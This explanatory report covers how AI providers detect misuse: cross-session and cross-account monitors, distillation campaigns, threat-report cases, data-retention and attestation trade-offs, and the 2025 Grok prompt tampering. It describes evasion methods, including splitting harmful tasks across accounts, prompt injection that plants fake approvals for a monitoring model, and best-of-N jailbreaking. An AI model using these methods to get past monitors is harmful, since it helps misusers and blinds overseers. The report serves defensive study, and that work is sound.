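Counting flags by account can expose disguised misuse while producing few false alarms. Suppose the 10 million daily sessions come from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and the provider investigates only accounts with at least three flagged sessions in a day. If 0.1% of harmless sessions trigger a false alarm at random, only about one harmless account every two days will reach three. If a misuser disguises requests so that each session has only a 10% chance of being flagged, that account has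 a 32% chance of reaching three flags on any one day, and more chances on the following days.

This calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. A crime novelist who triggers one will probably trigger more, so the true number of innocent suspects would be higher. The rule also counts flags only within an account. If the misuser had one session in each of twenty accounts, none could reach three flags, so the provider would have to link the accounts first.

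### Experiments with divided tasks

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the first tests of how much splitting up a request helps a misuser and how easily a defender can detect it. Earlier test questions were unsuitable because weak models without safeguards could already answer them or strong models did not refuse them. The researchers had a model write 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that strong models without refusals agreed on, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. Fifty biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

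The simulated attacker used a weak model to divide each question into harmless-looking parts, sent the parts to a strong model, and had the weak model combine the answers. The benefit to the attacker is

*Δ = r(attack) − r(weak)*

the share of questions answered correctly with the strong model's help, minus the share that the weak model gets right alone. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly everything and scored 1.3%. With divided questions the attacker scored 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of these correct answers were lucky guesses, but the weak model alone did little better than guessing.

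The researchers measured how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. It scored only 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. Training it on examples of the attacks it would face raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

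The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With a larger Llama model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for judging single prompts to 0.86 for judging users. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the history helped much more when the judge could reason about it. When simulated attackers also sent many harmless prompts, all the detectors raised more false alarms. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because ordinary prompts soon push old evidence out of a fixed window.

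This test was harder than real life in one respect, because its "harmless" prompts came from splitting up other questions about hazardous subjects, whereas most people ask a chatbot about things like recipes and spreadsheets. But the benchmark assumes that a provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user.

The 2026 study by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues does not make that assumption. Its simulated attacker uses a supervising model to split a hacking exercise among many agents in separate accounts, without giving any of them the overall goal. The supervisor could solve none of the difficult exercises alone, but solved 37–40% of them by directing stronger agents. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly all attacks that divided the task within a single conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

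Their defence groups similar conversations from all users while the service is running. For each new request, the software

- gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1
- converts the conversation into a list of numbers, *e*, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists
- finds the existing group whose centre *c* is most similar to *e*, or starts a new group if none is close enough
- sends the group's most suspicious extracts to a language model if the new request scores high or the group's highest scores add up to more than a set limit.

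The language model then decides whether the request belongs to a joint attack. Comparing a request with a limited number of group centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests take barely longer than under the standard monitor.

With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a false alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false alarm rate of 1.5%. Catching 85% raised the false alarm rate to 4.3% for the new monitor and 9.0% for the standard one.

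Despite this clear advantage, a 1.5% false alarm rate would interrupt about 150,000 harmless sessions a day on the invented service with 10 million daily sessions. Harmful sessions are also a thousand times rarer there than in the hardest of these tests, and the researchers found that the benefit shrank as harmless traffic grew. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have completed other parts of it.

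Six people then spent two months trying to beat the monitor, with full access to its scores and groupings. They found they could make related tasks look unrelated, so the researchers began comparing each request with several groups. Some attackers used prompt injection against the monitor, planting fake approvals in text that the monitoring model would read. The defence caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks better than expected, because attackers reused versions of the same prompt after switching accounts.

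Isak and Dressman keep track of what a user has obtained and ignore the reasons the user gives. Experts first list the parts needed for each kind of attack. For every session *j*, a model reads only the answers and records which parts they contain as a row of ones and zeros, *vⱼ*. The software combines the rows:

*V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ*

Once a part of an attack appears in any session, it stays in the user's total *V*. Harmless sessions do not reduce the total, and repeating a request adds nothing. The software raises an alert when a user has collected a set share of the parts for one attack.

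To produce realistic attacks, Isak and Dressman tried two harmful tasks on nine models, with 20 runs for each combination. One of the tasks was to create a phishing kit for stealing passwords. On average, the attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when a single message contained the whole task, 26% when the attacker spread the parts over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had a new session. Dividing the task hardly helped against two of the models.

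The study compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, about half of them malicious. The figures below for harmless scenarios, and Magnet's 95.5%, are calculated from the published results on the assumption that exactly half were malicious.

| What the detector examined | Malicious scenarios caught | Alerts that were correct | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
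| A user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 4.2% |
| Parts collected over all sessions (Magnet) | 75.0% | 95.5% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. Magnet caught about five more attacks than the second detector and raised one fewer false alarm. When an attacker repeated the same messages 25 times, Magnet caught 66% of attacks and the second detector caught 43%, though both detectors' results rose and fell with fewer repetitions.

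The share of correct alerts depends on how common misuse is, so a real service could not expect 95%. With one malicious user in 10,000 and the same error rates, Magnet would raise about 480 false alerts for every true one. That figure may be too high, because the harmless scenarios included failed attacks, which are easier than ordinary chats to mistake for successful attacks. Because Magnet ignores stated intent, it can also flag legitimate work, such as a web developer building a login page and an automatic email, which are two of the parts of a phishing kit. Magnet also cannot recognise an attack that no expert has listed, and its tests assumed that each attacker used one account.

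The monitoring models in all three studies were small or old by the standards of late 2026. A provider could use better ones, but attackers also have better models for dividing up their tasks.

### Distillation campaigns

The largest published cases of stateful detection concern illicit distillation of a rival's model. A single prompt sent to collect training data can look like any other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious of such prompts when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

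In February 2026 Anthropic attributed three campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

The volume, structure and narrow focus of the prompts set this traffic apart from normal use, although Anthropic does not say which of these it noticed first. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior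 Moonshot staff.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, holds the evidence for the attributions, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

Resellers make the links between accounts less reliable. The companies bought access through services that control large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so a shared payment method or internet address did not prove that two requests served the same purpose. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

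OpenAI found a more thinly spread campaign in July 2026. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that low-level activity began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern, an average of four per user, which is too few for a limit on individual use to stop. By 28 July, when OpenAI fully disrupted the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

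The users were trying to obtain the model's protected reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption. A shared pattern in the prompts connected the accounts. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, and it was unsure whether all the activity belonged together. The figure of 15,000 therefore counts suspicious users, who may belong to several groups.

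OpenAI uses machine learning and human review, among other methods, to find distillation. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, warning signs include scoring the model's answers, trying to extract its reasoning, and generating large amounts of artificial training data. Researchers who test models do some of these things too.

A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on Chinese distillation campaigns recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for personal subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. The agencies also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, because the distillers deliberately spread their work over several services. They say the campaigns began by late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. Some details are doubtful. For example,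 they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025.

### Hackers and propagandists

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and staff investigations had identified the accounts. The researchers chose these 832 from a larger group banned for the same reason because their records contained enough detail to classify what each person had done. They found 13,873 separate malicious actions.

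The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more advanced operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The selection of accounts could also matter, since those with detailed records may differ from the rest.

The most useful finding for detection is that the number of hacking techniques did not set the most dangerous user apart. The group behind the November 2025 campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The group differed in the software it had built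 around Claude, which let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Anthropic is therefore developing signals for long chains of automatic actions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, propaganda, weapons work and distillation. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so they cannot show which kinds of misuse are most common.

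The records behind these cases were sometimes detailed enough to identify individuals. Anthropic established that two of the operators in a spying operation against roughly fifty organisations were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. One was applying for a hacking job at a security company. The published account describes at length what the group did, but not what first drew Anthropic's attention to it.

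The report also shows that misuse can last for weeks. One thief used a stolen API key for about three weeks, and another campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to the attackers, added monitoring, and contacted authorities and some of the victims.

OpenAI's recent reports are mostly about covert propaganda, and some describe how an investigation began. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes how investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a much larger operation. It included an institute supposedly based in Israel, copied academic work, and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia.

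Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes another case, in which a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports that revealed a much wider network of secret operations.

The Russian half of OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a similar case. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create propaganda with its models. A classifier that looked only for propaganda could easily have missed these accounts, although their reports described a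 fake research centre whose employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

Such reports are valuable evidence, but their writers may exaggerate their success to please a superior. Investigators therefore have to compare them with what happened outside the chat, such as whether a newspaper published the planted article. They also need this outside evidence because one provider's records may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that misusers seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models.

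Brown and colleagues list Google's November 2025 threat report among those that prominently feature misuse spread over several accounts or sessions. According to Johnson, Google's experts also told reporters that Chinese companies buy thousands of individual accounts on black or grey markets.

### Why nobody knows the miss rate

Whether misusers fear detection depends partly on the chance that someone notices them, but these published cases cannot supply that number. The detection rate is

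*detected misuse / (detected misuse + undetected misuse)*

and a threat report contains only the detected part. If a provider bans 1,000 accounts, there may have been 1,100 misusers or 100,000. A rise in bans is just as ambiguous, because it could mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

Missed misuse is too rare to find efficiently by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions. In the invented service, the classifier misses 5 malicious sessions among almost 10 million, so reviewers would have to read about 2 million to find one. They would find more by reviewing the alerts that the second stage dismisses, which include about 9 or 10 malicious sessions among 9,900 harmless ones, or roughly one in a thousand. This review would reveal errors only in the second stage, not the first.

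Planted test cases can measure how much misuse investigators find and how much they miss. The provider asks testers to imitate misusers on the live service, without telling the investigators which accounts are involved, and counts how many of those accounts the investigators find. If they find 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate for that kind of misuse is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The accounts need realistic payments, sign-in histories and prompts, or the test will be too easy or too hard. The result also covers only methods that the testers thought of. The experiments on divided tasks share this limit, and they used simulated traffic instead of a provider's full system.

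Outside tip-offs can reveal methods that nobody thought to test. A bank, a victim, the police or another provider may discover misuse without relying on the provider's own detection. The provider can then check how many of those cases it had already found. Suppose it has found 200 misusers, outsiders report 50, and 30 appear on both lists. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is

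*N = 200 × 50 / 30 ≈ 333*

and the provider has found about 60% of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

However, the lists are unlikely to be independent. A careless gang that defrauds thousands of people is more likely to appear on both than a careful spy, who may appear on neither. This inflates the overlap, so the provider will overestimate its detection rate. Tip-offs are also scarce for misuse that leaves no obvious victim, such as distillation or early research for an attack.

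When investigators learn of a new method of misuse, they can search earlier conversations for it and count the cases that the previous system missed. This count gives a minimum for the number missed, but only for the period whose records the provider still has.

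## Can misuse be detected without the provider keeping or reading customers' data?

A provider can compare this week's requests with last week's only if somebody has kept last week's, and many customers may not let the provider keep them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. This arrangement appeals most to banks, law firms and health companies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions rules that tightly limit who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A company that lets another supplier hold such material may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts.

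Under ordinary ZDR, software still screens each request on arrival but has no earlier ones to set beside it, so stateful detection is impossible.

OpenAI offers zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers it approves. By default, it keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts and responses. Even under ZDR, some features store data. An uploaded file, for example, stays on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it.

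### From compulsory retention to storage by the customer

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, then Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it on other Claude models.

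Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking" as one reason for the rule. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is

*1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92*

The 500 attempts are conspicuous when viewed together, but software that discards each request before the next one arrives cannot compare them. Anthropic's other examples are espionage and extortion campaigns.

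Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it wrote that the rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it, but was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and instead previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August, a system meant to find patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers.

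Neither system had reached every customer by late November. PSP began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). EFS works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

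Anthropic made an exception for the waiting period. According to its *Covered Models*, eligible organisations may use the Fable models with ZDR in their own internal applications for a limited time. Classifiers still screen each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the option after misuse. But Anthropic has been supplying these organisations with its most capable generally available models without the stored conversations that it called essential in August. The exception is easier to defend for a known bank's internal tools than for an anonymous customer, but a thief who steals the bank's key can also use the models without having the conversations stored.

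### What each system stores, reads and reports

With EFS, the customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as a stolen login or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security staff fetch the case, read the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic.

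PSP starts from individual requests. According to Convective, when a classifier refers an exchange for further checks or a sampling rule selects it, the software encrypts the exchange and keeps it in the customer's storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the exchange's location, but no copy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company receives a narrow signal about the type of activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

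| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company that supplies the model | In the customer's cloud account | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing the text; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | OpenAI has one key, but cannot decrypt with it alone if the customer adds another |
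| What the software reads | Up to 30 days of prompts and outputs | A moving window of traffic | Each new request, then the stored selection |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Who reads flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who can act on the alert | Anthropic | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic | The customer and OpenAI |
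| Exceptions | Anthropic keeps flagged text, or text the law requires, for longer | Customers choose which protections to switch on | OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images for staff to review |

EFS has three optional parts: storage by the customer, encryption with the customer's own keys, and review by software alone. A company that says it uses EFS may have turned on only one of them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, so customers there also have to trust Amazon or Google.

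OpenAI also has a version called Private Retention, which stores the text in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff do not review the text unless the law requires them to. OpenAI can require Private Retention for particular models, even for customers approved for ZDR, if it gives written notice first.

Storing only a selection of exchanges exposes less text, but it can leave out the pieces of a divided task. If *q* is the chance that the classifier refers a request and *s* is the share of the remaining requests that the sampling rule picks, the chance that a request enters storage is

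*q + (1 − q)s*

Suppose a misuser divides an attack into six harmless-looking requests, and the software needs at least three of them to recognise it. With invented values of 10% for *q* and 5% for *s*, each request has a 14.5% chance of being stored, and the chance that at least three are stored is about 4%. If the classifier refers half of such requests instead, that chance rises to 70%. The second stage is therefore of little use against divided tasks unless the first classifier refers a large share of harmless-looking requests.

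The length of the window matters too, because an attacker who sends one part of a task each week never has more than five parts inside a 30-day window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic does not disclose the length of the EFS window and has never argued that detection requires 30 days.

A provider could instead delete the text and keep a summary for longer. Magnet, Isak and Dressman's detector, needs to store only a row of ones and zeros showing which parts of an attack a user has obtained. This record reveals far less than a transcript, but an investigator could not use it to check whether the software had misread an answer or to search old conversations for a newly discovered method. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on PSP, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia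 points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information.

### How a customer could check which software reads its text

A customer's encryption keys protect its stored text from the provider's staff, but the text must be readable on the provider's computers while the model processes it and the safety software checks it for misuse. A customer that relies on zero data retention (ZDR) is therefore trusting the provider to run only the software it has described and to discard the text afterwards.

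In August, the technical details of Private Safety Processing (PSP) were not public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI has since published a white paper and an implementation guide that explain how PSP should work, but customers cannot use either document to verify what is currently running on OpenAI's machines.

Remote attestation can provide some of that evidence. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer's memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's administrator sees only encrypted data from outside. Some graphics processors, which do most of the computation for a language model, now have a similar mode. The hardware also computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it has loaded, and signs a statement containing that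 hash with a key that the machine's operator cannot extract.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that uses these features to run a language model privately. Suppose the insurer wants to send a claim to it:

1. The machine that runs the model starts up inside the protected environment and creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves.
2. The machine asks its main processor and its graphics processor for signed evidence about their state, and includes its public key in the request.
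3. A verification service run by Intel, which made the main processor, checks the evidence and signs a single token that covers both processors.
4. The insurer's software checks Intel's signature, compares the measurements with published values, and confirms that nobody has left a debugging mode on.
5. It checks that the public key belongs to the machine in the token.
6. It encrypts the claim so that only that machine can read it. The machine runs the model, encrypts the answer and wipes the readable text.

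The fifth step prevents a simple fraud. Without it, someone between the insurer and the machine could pass on a genuine token along with their own public key, and then read everything the insurer sent. The token therefore contains the value

*d = SHA512(n ‖ k)*

where *n* is a fresh random number from the verification service and *k* is the machine's public key. The insurer's software computes the hash again from the key it received and ends the session if the result differs.

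The last step must also wipe the model's cache of intermediate calculations, because researchers have reconstructed prompts from unencrypted caches of this kind. OpenAI's ordinary ZDR terms allow an encrypted cache to stay on its machines for up to 24 hours.

### What the protection costs

*OpenPcc* compares its prototype to the same service with the protections off, across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The prototype ran Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. With the protections on, the median delay before the first token was 6.73% longer, and the median rate at which later tokens arrived was 3.78% lower. The largest increase in delay was 28.9%, for a single short prompt, where the model had little work to do.

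Checking the hardware takes about two seconds, but many requests can share one check. The average cost per request, in milliseconds, is

*2,032 / N + 1.53*

where *N* is the number of requests that share a token. A token lasts five minutes, long enough for the prototype to serve about 200 requests one after another, which brings the cost down to roughly 12 milliseconds each. Encrypting the calculation itself, so that no machine ever sees readable text, is far slower. *OpenPcc* cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, 25 times slower than people read.

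These results show that running a small model privately is practical. They don't cover a safety classifier or a store of earlier conversations, and a large model spread over many processors could behave differently.

Two of the design's privacy features hinder misuse detection. The machine wipes each request, which removes the history that stateful detection needs, and a relay hides who sent it, which makes it harder to link a misuser's accounts. To detect misuse, a provider would have to add a classifier inside the protected environment, along with encrypted storage that only approved software could open. Tetali, who leads a privacy team at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation and related tools can support strong safeguards without routine staff access. Tetali also lists challenges, including appeals, incidents and software updates, all of which may require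 someone to look inside the protected environment or change software that customers have already approved.

### What attestation leaves unproved

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show how well it works. Attestation can prove that a particular classifier ran even if that classifier misses half of all attacks. The customer also needs a way to connect the measurement to code that somebody has inspected. *OpenPcc* solves this by publishing code that anyone can rebuild and compare. A provider would be reluctant to publish its misuse classifier, because misusers could practise evading it. An outside auditor could inspect the classifier in confidence and publish its measurement, but then customers would have to trust the auditor.

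The same inspection has to cover what the classifier reports, because even one alert can reveal a lot if its category is specific. Ten categories and four levels of severity allow only 40 possible alerts, but a provider that wrote a category for "discusses buying a competitor" would learn a great deal from one alert about a bank. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement mentions attestation, so readers of either one have to trust the company's claim that only harmless signals leave the system.

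Attestation also moves trust to the companies that make the processors. *OpenPcc* treats this as an improvement over Apple's private cloud, where the company running the service also vouches for the hardware. It leaves side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or patterns of memory use, to the manufacturers. Its software also accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", which could let a session proceed on hardware with a known weakness. In describing the prototype, the paper mentions only one software measurement that the customer's program checks, the firmware's hash. Anyone building on the design should make sure that the program also checks the rest of the software, including the part that handles prompts.

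Attestation also cannot show what happened to the text before it reached the protected machine. If the insurer's own application sends a second copy of each claim to someone else, the token is still valid.

### When the customer is the suspect

Both companies' designs give the customer the evidence and the alerts, which works best when the customer is the victim. If someone steals the insurer's API key, each of the thief's requests may look ordinary, but the insurer knows which of its servers should be using the key and at what hours. Its staff can probably confirm the theft faster than Anthropic's could, and they have a strong incentive to do so.

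It also works against a dishonest claims handler if the alert reaches someone else. Safety Cases can feed into the systems where companies collect security alerts, so more than one person can see them. If the culprit is the only person watching, the alert warns them to stop or to delete the transcripts. A company that is itself misusing the AI gets the same warning.

PSP partly addresses this. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert whatever the customer does, and can act without the customer's consent. Convective reports that customers must not set their storage to delete records before the 30 days are up. An administrator could still delete a record by hand unless the storage is set to write-once, but OpenAI could then see from its index that the record was missing. It could not restore the text from the index, and it could detect that someone had replaced a record's text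 with something harmless only if the index includes a hash of each record.

For severe cases, OpenAI reserves a stronger power, Safety Retention, which lets it withdraw ZDR on certain models from a particular customer, keep the exchanges its classifiers flag, and have staff read them. But it must first give the customer written notice, so a guilty customer learns of the investigation and can move to another provider. Safety Retention also can't recover what the customer has already deleted.

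The public descriptions of EFS answer this question less fully. Alerts go directly to the customer, and Anthropic learns the outcome when the customer reports back. A company with something to hide could claim that a real alert was a false alarm. Anthropic can still block individual requests as they arrive, and it admits only eligible customers, which should keep out a fraudster with a new shell company. Its announcement does not explain what happens if an eligible customer ignores a serious alert or lies about it.

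Anthropic may also learn less from honest customers. It acknowledges that human review of alerts helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Under its 30-day rule, its own reviewers do this for many customers and can recognise a method they have seen in another customer's case. A bank's security team sees only the bank's cases and has to find the staff to review them. Gogia similarly argues that OpenAI's design moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

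Separate storage also makes it harder to detect an attacker who uses several customers' accounts. Suppose a thief has keys from ten companies and sends a tenth of an attack through each. The system that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested could connect such requests because it grouped similar conversations from all users. If each company's text sits in its own account under its own keys, the software needs permission to compare text across companies, which many of them want to prevent. OpenAI might notice ten alerts of the same category on the same day, but it could not read the text to find out whether they were related. Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts", but it didn't say in its announcement whether this includes accounts of different customers.

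### The risks of keeping conversations

Thieves can steal stored conversations, employees can browse them and courts can demand them. The amount at risk grows with traffic and storage time. A service with 10 million sessions a day that keeps everything for 30 days holds 300 million sessions. If it kept only the 0.1% that a classifier flags and a 5% sample of the rest, it would hold about 15 million. That is still a lot of private text, and the service would miss more harmful tasks that are split across sessions.

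Anthropic deletes most retained conversations after 30 days but can keep those that its software flags. Since most alerts on a large service are likely to be false, many of the conversations kept past 30 days may belong to innocent users.

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In June 2025 OpenAI told customers that, because of a court order, it had preserved data they presumed deleted, according to a summary of Jalan's *Private Inference vs Cloud AI*, a blog post for a company that sells private AI systems. The strongest legal argument for true ZDR is that a court cannot obtain text that nobody has kept. Storage by the customer offers less protection. A demand served on the provider would not reach the text, but a court can order the insurer to hand over its own records. Convective warns buyers that their retention policies have to cover encrypted records in their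 own storage.

Storage by the customer may be worse for the insurer's employees than storage by Anthropic. A claims handler who asks the assistant how to raise a complaint about a manager might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the question than a colleague in the security department. Anthropic's design protects the insurer's secrets from Anthropic but leaves the handler's privacy dependent on the insurer's rules. The insurer could limit this harm by letting reviewers open only the transcripts that an alert refers to, and by forbidding managers to use them for anything except investigating that alert.

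The law also limits how private these systems can be. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images that its software flags so that staff can check them. If the software is wrong, staff will see a private photograph that the customer expected nobody at OpenAI to see.

### Records of the reviewers' own access

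A provider that keeps conversations can restrict who opens them and record each access. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, no employee can read a retained conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic records every access in a log that it describes as "tamper-proof" and that reviewers cannot suppress or modify.

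This should deter a curious reviewer. It is weaker evidence for a customer who distrusts Anthropic, because the company runs both the log and the controlled route. An outside witness to the log would strengthen the evidence.

Eligible organisations can get closer to this by adding their own encryption keys and audit logs of access to their data. If the key sits in a service that the customer controls, the service can record each request to use it. The customer can compare this record with the provider's list of reviews and ask about any use of the key that does not match a listed review. Software that scans conversations automatically will also use the key all day. The customer's record therefore has to separate those uses from a person's, or one improper reading could go unnoticed among thousands of scans.

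An access log has to record why someone opened a conversation, as well as who opened it and when. If a reviewer opens forty conversations from one law firm, the log should link each to an alert, so that someone else can check whether the alert justified opening the conversation. A complete log cannot show what the reviewer remembered or wrote down, but it gives the firm a list of people to question if the contents later become public.

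## What can the records show when the misuser runs the system?

A log of reviewers' access is of little use if the reviewers' manager can order someone to delete the entries. People with authority over a model can also change its standing instructions for everyone at once or use a version without safeguards, which no outside user can do.

### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such answer to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Users posted the strange answers. According to CNBC Africa, xAI did not comment until late on Thursday.

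According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the Wednesday to the system prompt of the bot that replies on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that xAI reversed the change.

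xAI's statement didn't quote the inserted words, name the person, or explain how they avoided the review. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but that was only another model output. xAI could date the change to within minutes, so some record of it probably survived. That record evidently did not stop the change, and the public has only xAI's summary of it.

xAI promised three remedies. A context integrity check would have supplied one of them and part of another.

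| Promise | Would a context integrity check supply it? |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public software repository, so that anyone can review changes | Partly. It could confirm that the running prompt matches the published one, but outsiders would need proof that the check ran |
| Add measures so that employees cannot change the prompt without review | Yes, if software compares the prompt in every request with an approved version that the editor cannot replace |
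| Have a team watch for bad answers around the clock | No. The check examines what goes into the model, not what comes out |

The second promise shows why the timing of a check matters. xAI already reviewed changes before they went live, but someone bypassed that review. A check that runs with each request examines the prompt about to reach the model, so it doesn't depend on how the new text got there.

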